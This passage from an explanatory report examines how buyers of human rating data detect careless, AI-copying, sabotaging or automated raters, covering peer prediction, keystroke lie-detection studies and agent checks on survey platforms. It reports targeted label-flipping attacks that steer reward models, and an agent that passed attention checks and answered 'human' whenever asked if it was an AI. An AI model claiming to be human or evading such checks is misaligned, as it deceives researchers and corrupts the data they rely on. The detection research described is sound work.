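Large projects usually add other checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a multi-country preference dataset, used attention tests for 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase and asked for written reasons for 28% of judgements once real collection began. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The grounds included pasted reasons and suspected AI use, which the researchers could look for only because they had asked for text.

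### Asking the same question twice

Gold questions exclude close calls, since nobody knows the right answer to those. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. In their model, a rater does so with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where η is again the share of items the rater attends to, and δ is the share of attended items on which the second answer is effectively a fresh coin flip. The table uses δ = 0.1 and, for the expert, the same weak agreement on close calls as before (c = 0.2).

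| Share of items the rater attends to | Matches an expert | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 95% |
| Four fifths | 58% | 86% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

To distinguish the first two raters with a 5% chance of error in each direction, a buyer needs about 110 repeated pairs or an expert's labels on about 6,500 pairs.

This advantage disappears if δ is large. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small because an attentive person should remember what they prefer. But in the drift-diffusion example, the careful rater contradicted their own answer to the hard pair about 48% of the time, which corresponds to δ = 0.96. With δ that high, even a fully attentive rater is almost indistinguishable from someone flipping a coin.

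Repeated items also catch carelessness only when it makes a rater's answers inconsistent. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass every time, and so will one whose chatbot gives the same answer twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the attentive rater in the table would match about 19 times and the coin flipper about 10, so the check would identify the coin flipper. The rater who skips a fifth of the items would match about 17 times, which is too close to 19 to reliably distinguish that rater from the attentive one.

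### Attentive people without a settled preference

Even a reliable finding of inconsistency doesn't show that a rater was careless. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Later survey researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and count the conflicting scores for "Hello" among them.

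Other people do care about the subject but form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. In the PRISM data, one rater gave an AI's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem fair or evasive, and an attentive person could notice either quality first.

A buyer can replace a careless rater, but if a question gives nobody a basis for a preference, the replacement will be just as inconsistent. The buyer should then drop the question, rewrite it or offer an "unsure" option. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, and that raters did not divide into a good group and a bad one.

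The causes of inconsistent answers are hard to tell apart in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement problems such as misreading, and 1 genuine but unsettled opinion. They reported that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this is partly circular because they used the content to decide which answers were non-attitudes. Another rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests, worded in different technical terms, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers attribute the difference to the wording, but a moment's inattention could have produced the same scores.

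*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which people in the US rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the high-inconsistency raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. A buyer who filtered out inconsistent raters would therefore get stricter labels, and possibly less noisy ones.

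For this result, the researchers measured consistency without repeating items. They divided the variation in each person's scores among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, by the variation among random sets of prompts that the person had rated. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so someone who gives a low score to a question about hiding one's own address and a high score to one about finding a stranger's may count as inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. Someone who scores everything on certain themes near 100 will tend to count as consistent and have a high average, which could explain part of the 13-point difference.

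The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The figure would match all 28 flips if there were about 150 prompts, or the 17 alone if there were about 91. If it combines both sets, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. The researchers did not test a randomly chosen half, which might have produced some of the same changes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

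### Peer prediction with the chatbot's label held fixed

A different weakness of agreement checks is that people can agree without doing the work. If only 5% of comments are toxic, two raters who answer "not toxic" every time will agree on everything. An established method of peer prediction, the correlated agreement mechanism, corrects for this. It adds a point when two raters agree on the same item and subtracts one when the first rater's answer to that item matches the second rater's answer to a different item. The two raters who always answer "not toxic" gain a point and lose a point each time, so they score zero.

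This correction fails when raters copy from a chatbot, because the copied answers vary from item to item as honest ones do. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore measure only the agreement between raters that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

1. The buyer has a chatbot answer the questions and groups the items by its label.
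2. For each item the rater answered, the program picks a random peer who answered it too, and adds a point if they agree.
3. The program picks another item from the same group that the peer answered, and subtracts a point if the peer's answer to it matches the rater's answer to the first item.
4. It averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

When there are more than two possible answers, the program first uses the data to determine which combinations of answers count as agreement. A combination counts if its answers occur together more often than chance would predict within a group.

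Suppose the right answer is yes for half the items and no for the other half. Two honest raters are each right 80% of the time and a chatbot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two people who copy the chatbot agree 100% of the time, so scoring raters by plain agreement rewards copying.

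Among the items that the chatbot labels yes, the right answer is yes for 90%, so each honest rater says yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Two honest raters both say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.58. If their answers were independent within this group, that probability would be 0.74² ≈ 0.548. The difference, 0.032, is the covariance of their answers, and it is positive because both raters tend to notice when the chatbot is wrong. The copiers say yes to every item in the group, so their covariance is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The covariances are the same for the items that the chatbot labels no.

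| Pair of raters | Agreement | Covariance | Covariance with the chatbot's label fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 68% | 0.09 | 0.032 |
| One honest rater, one copier | 74% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

For yes/no items, the expected score is twice the covariance in the last column, or about 0.065 for the honest pair.

### What the method guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. Under the stronger one, no strategy can raise the expected score by more than a small error, even if a rater thinks about each item and then blends their own answer with the chatbot's. This requires that, once the buyer's chatbot label is known, a copier's label gives almost no further information about the right answer or other copiers' labels. In the worked example, any remaining relationships would have to stay below about half a percentage point. The requirement generally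 failed in tests with five language models. Even separate runs of the same model remained related after the researchers controlled for a third run.

The weaker guarantee covers people who answer honestly on some items and copy a chatbot or guess on the rest. It requires that, among items the buyer's chatbot labels the same way, honest answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to each other or to honest answers. Expected scores are then highest when everyone answers honestly. This requirement generally held on real data when the buyer and the copiers used the same model.

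These guarantees depend on raters trying to maximise their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that honesty may stop being the best strategy if what a rater gains is not proportional to the score. A bonus for reaching a pass mark, like the one in the gold-question contract, is not proportional to the score.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In one, five people had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary raters and two experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Nobody knew who had cheated, so the researchers treated the original raters as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten.

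The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A method no better than chance scores 0.5. The last column gives the 10th percentile across trials.

| Method | Toxic comments | Pairs of AI answers | Pairs of AI answers, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Estimating each rater's error rates | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
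| Peer prediction without the chatbot's label | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction with the chatbot's label | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Holding the chatbot's label fixed helped only slightly on toxic comments but a lot on preference comparisons, where the other methods sometimes ranked cheaters above honest raters. This result is the best evidence that an output check can detect copying when the rater only clicks. In most of the tests, the chatbot's labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

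An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify penalising anyone on this score alone. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters catches about 43% of cheaters. If 9% of raters cheat, fewer than half of those flagged are cheaters. Part of the problem is that each rater judges too few items. In the worked example, an honest rater with 180 items, about the average in the preference data, would outscore a copier only about 84% of the time, even though every assumption holds exactly.

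The buyer also has to guess which chatbot people are using. Suppose the copiers use a different chatbot that is also right 90% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the errors the buyer's chatbot makes. With the buyer's label fixed, the copiers' covariance is 0.148, more than four times the honest pair's. Real chatbots share many errors, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely chatbot and keeping the lowest. If every copier uses a different chatbot, older methods work well because the copiers no longer agree so closely.

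The check gets weaker on questions with right answers as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the example were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the honest pair's covariance would fall from 0.032 to 0.0036, and the buyer would need about 80 times as many items for the same precision. The tests used GPT-4 and several weaker models, all now well behind the best. The check need not weaken on questions of taste, since people may share preferences that a chatbot doesn't predict.

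### Many good answers and honest minorities

All these checks work best when there are only a few possible answers. If ten people each write a good explanation of why bleach and vinegar are dangerous together, no two will match. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension in which GPT-4 converts written reviews into 19 numbers that a program can compare, but they call it a preliminary step. Rzeszotarski and Kittur turned to browser logs because of open-ended writing tasks like the bleach example.

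A more serious problem is that agreement checks can reject honest people with unusual views. Suppose 30% of the items in a job divide people by values, so that 80% of raters choose A and 20% choose B. On the other items, any two attentive raters agree 90% of the time. An attentive rater from the majority then agrees with a random peer on about 87% of all items, and an attentive rater from the minority on 69%. A careless rater from the majority who flips a coin on a fifth of the items still agrees with a random peer about 80% of the time. An agreement cut-off of 75% would keep the careless rater and remove the attentive rater from the minority.

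*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that standard agreement measures encourage removing people who disagree, because doing so raises the score. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) similarly notes that majority labels can under-represent minority raters. *PluriHarms* provides evidence that some disagreement is real information, since models that took account of who was rating predicted harm scores better than models of the consensus. Peer prediction has a similar bias because it compares each rater with randomly chosen peers, most of whom belong to the majority.

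A low agreement score alone can't show why someone disagrees with the other annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people judged whether German TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded one candidate who passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the others. This person's average kappa was 0.13, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The candidate may have been careless on the real items, misunderstood the question, or had a different idea of what counts as negative. Asking the candidate to explain a few answers would have helped distinguish these causes.

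### Whether correct AI-assisted answers do harm

A rater who copies a good chatbot will probably pass the gold questions, answer repeated items consistently and agree with most peers. Peer prediction with a fixed chatbot label may detect the copying, but it doesn't show whether a buyer should object to it.

There is a good case for accepting copied labels if the buyer wants correct answers to factual questions. In the worked example, the copier is right 90% of the time and the honest rater 80%, so a single copied label is about as accurate as a majority vote of three honest raters (89.6%). Velutharambath and colleagues also say that AI use may be less of a concern in factual tasks, or in studies that are openly about people working with AI. Of the 127 researchers in their survey who described the effects of AI use, 15 said that its acceptability or prevalence depended on the task.

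The first argument against copying a chatbot is that it removes independent judgements. A majority vote is right 94.2% of the time with five honest raters and 98.0% with nine, but it stays at 90% with any number of copiers. A few copiers may do no harm, since if two of the five raters copy, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than with five honest raters. If three copy, the chatbot's answer always wins the vote and accuracy falls to 90%. The buyer has then paid five people for one chatbot label, and the copiers' agreement makes that label look more reliable than it is.

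For preferences, the loss is greater, because the opinion itself is the data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers used these labels to test models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The models seemed better because they were being compared with labels that people had adopted from a model. These participants saw the suggestions openly and could reject them, so secret copying could distort a test at least as much.

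A correct AI-assisted answer does little harm when the buyer needs one right label and has no better source, but it does harm when the buyer needs an independent check on a chatbot or wants to know what people think. Of the 127 researchers, 24 worried about answers becoming more alike, and 12 worried about training future systems on those answers.

Peer prediction with a fixed chatbot label suits the second kind of buyer because it rewards what people add to the chatbot's answer. But it gives no credit to someone who considers each item carefully and always reaches the chatbot's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish harmful copying from productive use of AI.

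## Raters who deceive on purpose

The contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. They felt guilty at first, but were "not sure how much of a difference it actually makes" when hundreds of other people were rating too. A single anonymous interview shows that deliberate sabotage happens, but not how common it is. Crowdsourcing researchers have long allowed for both careless and deliberately bad answers. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), for example, attribute bad labels to unintentional errors by unreliable workers and intentional errors by malicious ones.

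### Random answers and inverted answers

The two habits produce different patterns in a rater's answers. Suppose an honest rater matches 80% of gold answers, makes errors independently of other raters, and gives the same answer 95% of the time when a pair comes up twice. The table compares this rater with four others, including an occasional liar who lies about the same items each time.

| Rater | Matches gold answers | Agrees with an honest rater | Repeats own answer |
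|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 68% | 95% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always inverts | 20% | 32% | 95% |
| Guesses on 10% of items | 77% | 66% | about 90% |
| Inverts 5% of items | 77% | 66% | 95% |

Constant inversion is the easiest to detect. Out of 50 gold questions, the honest rater gets about 40 right, the guesser 25 and the inverter 10. Once the buyer notices, they can reverse the inverter's labels to get labels that are right 80% of the time, but they can't recover anything from the guesser's labels.

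Repeating items exposes raters who guess, but not those who deliberately choose the worse answer, who are as consistent as honest raters. Checking response times probably also exposes only the guessers, since nobody can reliably pick the worse answer without reading.

### Lying about a few items

A rater who inverts a share x of the items matches 0.8 − 0.6x of the gold answers. If x is 5%, the rater scores 77%, only three points below an honest rater's 80%. With 50 gold questions, the standard error of an honest rater's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, so the drop is easily mistaken for chance.

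With about 700 gold questions per rater, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, so the 3-point drop equals two standard errors. A cut-off at 77% would still miss half of these liars, because their scores vary too. To miss only 5% of the liars and wrongly flag only 5% of honest raters, the buyer would need about 2,000 gold questions per rater.

Easier gold questions help detect deceptive raters. If honest raters match 98% of them, a rater who inverts 5% of their answers scores about 93%, and roughly 180 questions give the same error rates. But easier questions are also the easiest for a rater to recognise as tests, and they don't cover close calls, where a lie is hard to distinguish from a difference in taste.

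A low score also doesn't prove deceit. A rater who guesses on a tenth of the items has the same gold score and the same agreement with others as a rater who reverses the answers on a twentieth. Their scores differ only on repeated items, by less than five points.

If a rater lies only about a subject that has no gold questions, their score doesn't drop. Suppose a rater whose honest labels are 80% accurate inverts only their labels on one such subject, which makes up 10% of the items. They still match 80% of the gold answers, but 80% of their labels on that subject are wrong.

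Spreading the gold questions evenly across subjects helps only if the buyer also scores each subject separately. With 50 questions spread over ten subjects, five would be about the affected subject, and the rater's overall score would fall to 74%, about one standard error below normal. On those five questions, this rater would get at most one right about 74% of the time, compared with 0.7% for an honest rater. A buyer who checked all ten subjects this way would still wrongly flag 6% or 7% of honest raters on at least one, so after a bad result the buyer should ask more questions on that subject before accusing the rater.

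### What a few false labels do to a model

The contractor can reasonably doubt that the false labels will make a difference if they are spread thinly. Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time on a certain type of comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels exactly scores A 1.39 higher than B. The table shows how this score gap changes when some of the labels are flipped.

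| Share of labels inverted | Labels favouring A | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.5% (one rater in 200) | 79.7% | 1.37 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.21 |
| One third (one rater in three) | 60% | 0.41 |
| Two thirds (two raters in three) | 40% | −0.41 |

One saboteur among 200 equally busy raters has little effect. But if only three people rate answers on a specialised subject, one saboteur removes about 70% of the learned difference, and two reverse it. Raters who choose at random can shrink the difference to zero but can't reverse it on average. In most large preference datasets, only one person judges each comparison, so having hundreds of other raters doesn't help with any particular comparison that a saboteur judges.

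Experiments also suggest that it matters a great deal which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites work in which reversing a small, selected subset of preference labels could steer a model towards an attacker's chosen behaviour. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), researchers reversed between a quarter and all of the labels in a targeted part of HH-RLHF. Two small reward models became less accurate, and were least accurate when all the targeted labels were false. They also gave higher scores to material that models trained on the original labels scored low. Software reversed the labels in this second study, so it did not test whether a human rater could submit false labels unnoticed.

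Developers can partly correct for false labels during training. If they know that 5% of labels are inverted, they can work backwards from the recorded 77% to the true figure: (0.77 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 80%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible version, which estimates the chance of a reversed label for each comparison from that comparison's features. This method should work best when errors follow a pattern, such as being more common on difficult pairs. A saboteur's lies may follow a different pattern, or none that the program can find. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes defences against deliberate reversals in datasets collected before training, and describes such defences as a gap in the research.

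### Keystrokes in false reviews and essays

Process signals could help if lying changes the way people work. Psychologists have reason to expect that it does, because a liar has to hold back the truth, make up something else and keep it plausible. This takes mental effort, which might show up as pauses and corrections.

Banerjee, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Keystroke Patterns as Prosody in Digital Writings*, had each participant on Mechanical Turk write two texts of at least 100 words, one truthful and one deceptive. Some reviewed a restaurant they liked, then wrote a false review of one they disliked or had never visited. Others argued for their real opinion on gun control or gay marriage, then for the opposite one. About half of the design put the false text first. The researchers disabled pasting and collected 2,600 texts.

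Some people type faster than others, so each participant also retyped both of their texts. The researchers divided each time measurement from composing by the same measurement from retyping. If someone took 300 milliseconds per word when composing and 200 when retyping, the result was 1.5.

They then trained a classifier to recognise the deceptive texts, first from the words alone. Next they added six time measurements, such as the time per keystroke and the gap between words, and counts of three editing actions (deletions, arrow keys and mouse selections of text). The table shows accuracy on all the texts and on each person's first text alone.

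| Topic | All texts, words only | All texts, with keystrokes | First texts, words only | First texts, with keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 73.9% | 74.6% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Gun control, support | 86.5% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Gun control, oppose | 88.5% | 90.8% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Gay marriage, support | 92.5% | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Gay marriage, oppose | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.8% |

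Adding keystrokes improved accuracy by between 0 and 3.5 percentage points, or 1.4 on average, and the full set of keystroke measurements gave a statistically significant gain at the 5% level in only four of the ten comparisons. Most of the accuracy came from the words, and so from an output check. Banerjee and colleagues did not report how well keystrokes worked alone, so the small gain could mean that keystrokes contain little information about lying or that they mostly duplicate information already in the words.

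The signs of lying also reversed between topics. People made more corrections in false restaurant reviews than in true ones, but fewer in false essays than in sincere ones. False reviews took longer to type, but in the essays, truthful writers typed more slowly overall. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a false review is hard work because the writer has to invent facts about a place, whereas most people already know the arguments on both sides of gun control. A rule that treats many corrections as a sign of lying would therefore be more likely to flag a sincere essay than a false one.

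### Other studies of typed lies

Other experiments have also found signs of lying in keystrokes, but the signs vary between experiments. In *Detecting deceptive chat-based communication using typing behavior and message cues*, Derrick, Meservy and colleagues (2013) had a chatbot interview people and collected 1,572 false and 1,590 true replies. The false replies took longer, contained fewer words and had more edits. This matches the restaurant reviews, perhaps because people lying in a live chat also have to invent details.

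In *Keyboard dynamics discrepancies between baseline and deceptive eyewitness narratives*, Tomas, Tsimperidis and colleagues (2021) asked people to type true or false witness statements and compared each person's typing with an earlier sample of their own. Liars typed more slowly but spent less time in total. A buyer who looked only at total time would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who looked at typing speed.

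The most impressive accuracy is in detecting lies about identity. Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018), in *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, asked people 18 questions, such as their name and city of birth. Half answered as themselves, and half answered under a false identity they had just memorised from a card. Six questions asked for details that were not on the card, such as the person's zodiac sign. Four models trained on 40 people correctly classified 90% to 100% of 20 new people, and 86% to 91% of 151 people who took part online.

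These models depended heavily on wrong answers, which are an output signal. Among the first 40 people, liars got 81 of their 120 answers to the unexpected questions wrong, while honest people got 3 of 120 wrong. Without the count of wrong answers, accuracy on the 20 new people fell to about 68%. Timing contributed something, since a typical liar took 3.5 seconds to start typing, compared with 1.6 seconds for a typical honest person.

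The trick of asking an unexpected question is hard to apply to preference ratings. A birth date determines a zodiac sign, so the researcher can check one answer against the other, but nothing determines which of two answers a rater really prefers. A buyer could ask which gas answer A mentions in the bleach example. This would catch a rater who hadn't read the answer, but not a saboteur who had.

Researchers at Brigham Young University reported similarly high accuracy, 95.5%, in detecting false entries in online forms. Meridian Magazine reports that more than 1,000 people typed in their own details and other people's. But people type their own name and email address all the time, so the models may have detected unfamiliar text instead of lying. According to Biometric Update, one of the researchers proposed using the method to pick out the most suspicious tenth of applications for further identity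 checks. This is a more modest use than the accuracy figure might suggest.

### Lying with a single click

Lying in a preference comparison takes much less invention than writing a false review. *Telling Lies* explains that open-ended questions should make a liar invent more than yes/no questions do, since the liar has to choose a lie from many possibilities and check that it is plausible. A rater comparing two answers can lie only by clicking the button for the one they don't prefer.

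Even so, simple lies take slightly longer in the laboratory. *Lying takes time* (2017), a meta-analysis of 114 studies, found an average delay of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect, though the delay itself can be tiny. In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues asked 42 students yes/no questions about what they had done that day, using the colour of the response labels to indicate whether to lie. At the start, lies took 148 to 222 milliseconds longer than true answers, depending on the group.

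A delay of a fifth of a second is measurable when people answer hundreds of one-line questions, but preference comparisons can run to several hundred words. If a rater's times vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and each lie adds 0.2 seconds, the rater would have to lie about 90,000 times before the average delay reached two standard errors. The buyer would also need to know which answers were lies to average them separately.

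Practice can shrink the delay further. Van Bockstaele and colleagues next had one group lie on three quarters of the questions, and the group's delay fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds. When the group went back to lying half the time, the delay rose to 180 milliseconds, but it was only 24 on the questions they had practised lying about. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* describes the effect of practice as still disputed. If the result holds for raters, someone who inverts most comparisons would soon show little delay, even though each comparison is new.

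### Mouse movements in faked questionnaires

The closest laboratory match to a rating task is probably a questionnaire that people fake by clicking. In *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* (Monaro, Mazza and colleagues, 2021), 120 people filled in two short questionnaires twice, once honestly and once as if they wanted to impress an employer. Models using their response times and mouse movements recognised faked sessions with 76% to 83% accuracy on one questionnaire, but only 55% to 57% on the other, where guessing would give 50%.

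Monaro and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. The first questionnaire had short, simple items ("Sometimes I'm too impatient"), while many items in the second were long or contained negations. Complicated sentences slow everyone down, which makes the extra time that lying takes harder to detect. If this explanation is right, that extra time should be even harder to detect when raters are judging long AI answers.

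The higher figure may also depend less on lying than it appears to. The most useful measurement was average vertical mouse speed, which was negative for fakers (−0.0021) and positive for honest people (0.0012). The opposite signs mean the cursor moved in opposite directions, so the measurement probably recorded which button people chose. That would make it another output signal, like the number of boxes ticked in Rzeszotarski and Kittur's noun experiment. Response time differed far less, averaging 5.4 seconds for fakers and 4.7 for honest people. The groups overlapped so much that a randomly chosen faked session would be slower than a randomly chosen honest one only about 59% of the time.

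People sometimes lie faster than they tell the truth. One theory holds that fakers have a role in mind, answer quickly when an answer fits it, and hesitate when an answer doesn't. Röhner and Holden (2021), in *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, tested this with scales of 12 and 16 items, without warning people that their faking might be detected. They studied four kinds of faking: pretending to be high or low on extraversion, and high or low on enjoyment of thinking. Only pretending to be extraverted produced the expected hesitation.

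Their method also requires both high and low answers from each person. Only 20 of the 76 people who pretended to be extraverted gave both, so the other 56 could not be tested. Those 56 would have had suspiciously high scores, but that again is visible in the answers.

### Lies to order and lies by choice

Banerjee's team and both of Monaro's teams told people when to lie, so they knew for certain which answers were false. But people lying on instruction are poor stand-ins for the contractor, who wanted to damage the models and had time to get used to doing so. Of the 196 people Banerjee's team asked, 152 had found the truthful text easier to write, whereas someone who sabotages ratings every day may not find deception difficult.

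People can also change their behaviour if they know what the software measures. *Lying takes time* separately analysed 17 studies, with 348 participants, and found that response-time tests were vulnerable to such countermeasures. Monaro and colleagues argued in 2018 that nobody could control dozens of typing measurements at once, but they did not test this.

Many of these methods also compare liars with a known honest sample, such as retyped text or an earlier truthful statement. A company that employs the same contractors for months could record each person's normal behaviour, but if a contractor has been lying from the start, the record will contain the lies. If a dishonest contractor reads every pair attentively before choosing the worse answer, their reading times and scrolling may also look the same as an honest rater's.

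Asking raters to explain their choices would make sabotage more work and give the buyer text to check. A preference for the bleach recipe is hard to justify in writing. When the two answers are closer in quality, though, the saboteur can praise the worse answer's real merits, which is more like arguing the other side of a familiar debate than inventing a restaurant visit. Suppose a classifier could still recognise 80% of false explanations and 80% of honest ones, roughly the accuracy on first restaurant reviews. If 50 of 1,000 explanations were false, it would flag 40 of them and 190 honest ones, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

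## Software agents that pose as human respondents

A rater can hand the whole task to an agent, a language model connected to software that sends the model the contents of a web page and carries out the clicks and typing the model specifies. Given the bleach pair, an agent could select A, write a sentence about chlorine gas and press submit. Software would then have produced both the answer and the behaviour recorded in the process log. When a rater pastes in a chatbot's text or lies on purpose, the log still records a person scrolling, clicking and typing.

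*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* calls the use of a software agent to answer in a person's place "full delegation", and a person's use of a chatbot for some of the work "partial mediation". Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, point out that someone who submits a chatbot's answers by hand can still reject a bad one, whereas full delegation removes this last human check. People don't always make that check, though. The researchers who distinguished full delegation from partial mediation received survey answers such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

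Most tests of agents use surveys instead of preference comparisons, but the browser events are much the same.

### Questions meant to catch machines

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that a language-model respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Survey researchers had long treated careful, coherent answers as good data, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) describes this rule of thumb as unreliable.

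OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, did equally well. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had it complete a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It passed every attention check, including a question about how often the respondent had done something absurd, such as riding a dinosaur to work. Its stated age always matched the year of birth it gave later when the prompt included a demographic profile, but only 28% of the time without one. When asked whether it was a human or an AI, it answered "human" every time, although no prompt had told it to pretend.

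Three other checks did identify Operator. It pasted its written answers instead of typing them, and its sessions came from data centres and had nearly identical device settings. It also answered questions that most people can't, such as how to write a short program in Fortran, an old programming language. However, no humans took the survey, so the researchers could not say how many honest people these checks would flag.

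In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific compared seven methods on a survey that 125 people completed once and five agents completed 25 times each. Four of the agents were based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and Prolific built the fifth to avoid detection.

| Check | Agent surveys caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
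| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |

The questions people should not be able to answer caught fewer than half of the agent surveys here and flagged nearly a third of the people. These were not the questions Operator had answered, but the result shows why a test that includes no people can mislead. The visual illusions caught every agent, but 29% of people failed them too, so failing them would be a poor reason to reject anyone's work.

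Attention checks were even weaker than the table suggests, because Gordon says that only Prolific's own agent failed them at a significant rate. The five agents together failed the checks in 40 of 125 surveys (32%). Even if Prolific's agent failed in all 25 of its surveys, the other four must have failed in at least 15 of their 100, and that minimum is about the same as the human failure rate.

### Prolific's agent check

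Prolific launched its agent check in February 2026. The check looks for signs of an automated browser, so it works on every type of question, unlike Prolific's earlier check for pasted chatbot answers. Prolific has not published how it detects these signs.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people (125 in Gordon's own article). This result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%, since a check with that rate would flag nobody in a group of 124 about one time in 20. The people had unusually high approval ratings on Prolific, so they may not represent the full range of participants and devices.

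The perfect detection rate is less certain than 125 successes would normally make it, because repeated runs of the same agent tend to leave similar traces. The check recognised all five agents tested, but a sixth could conceivably pass as human every time. Prolific included an agent designed to avoid detection, but the same company built both that agent and the check.

The researchers then used the check in a study of survey companies, where it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The abstract of the study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), instead describes 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

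The low figure also limits the false positive rate. If the check wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it would have flagged about 115 of the 4,800 even if none were agents. It flagged fewer than 48, so its false positive rate in those samples can't have been much above 1%. All of those flags could still be false alarms. On Mechanical Turk, even a false positive rate of 2.4% would explain only about 10 of the roughly 64 flags.

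Those 64 were probably not all language-model agents. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey beat humans on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. A weak or badly instructed agent might also answer poorly, so this comparison doesn't completely rule out agents.

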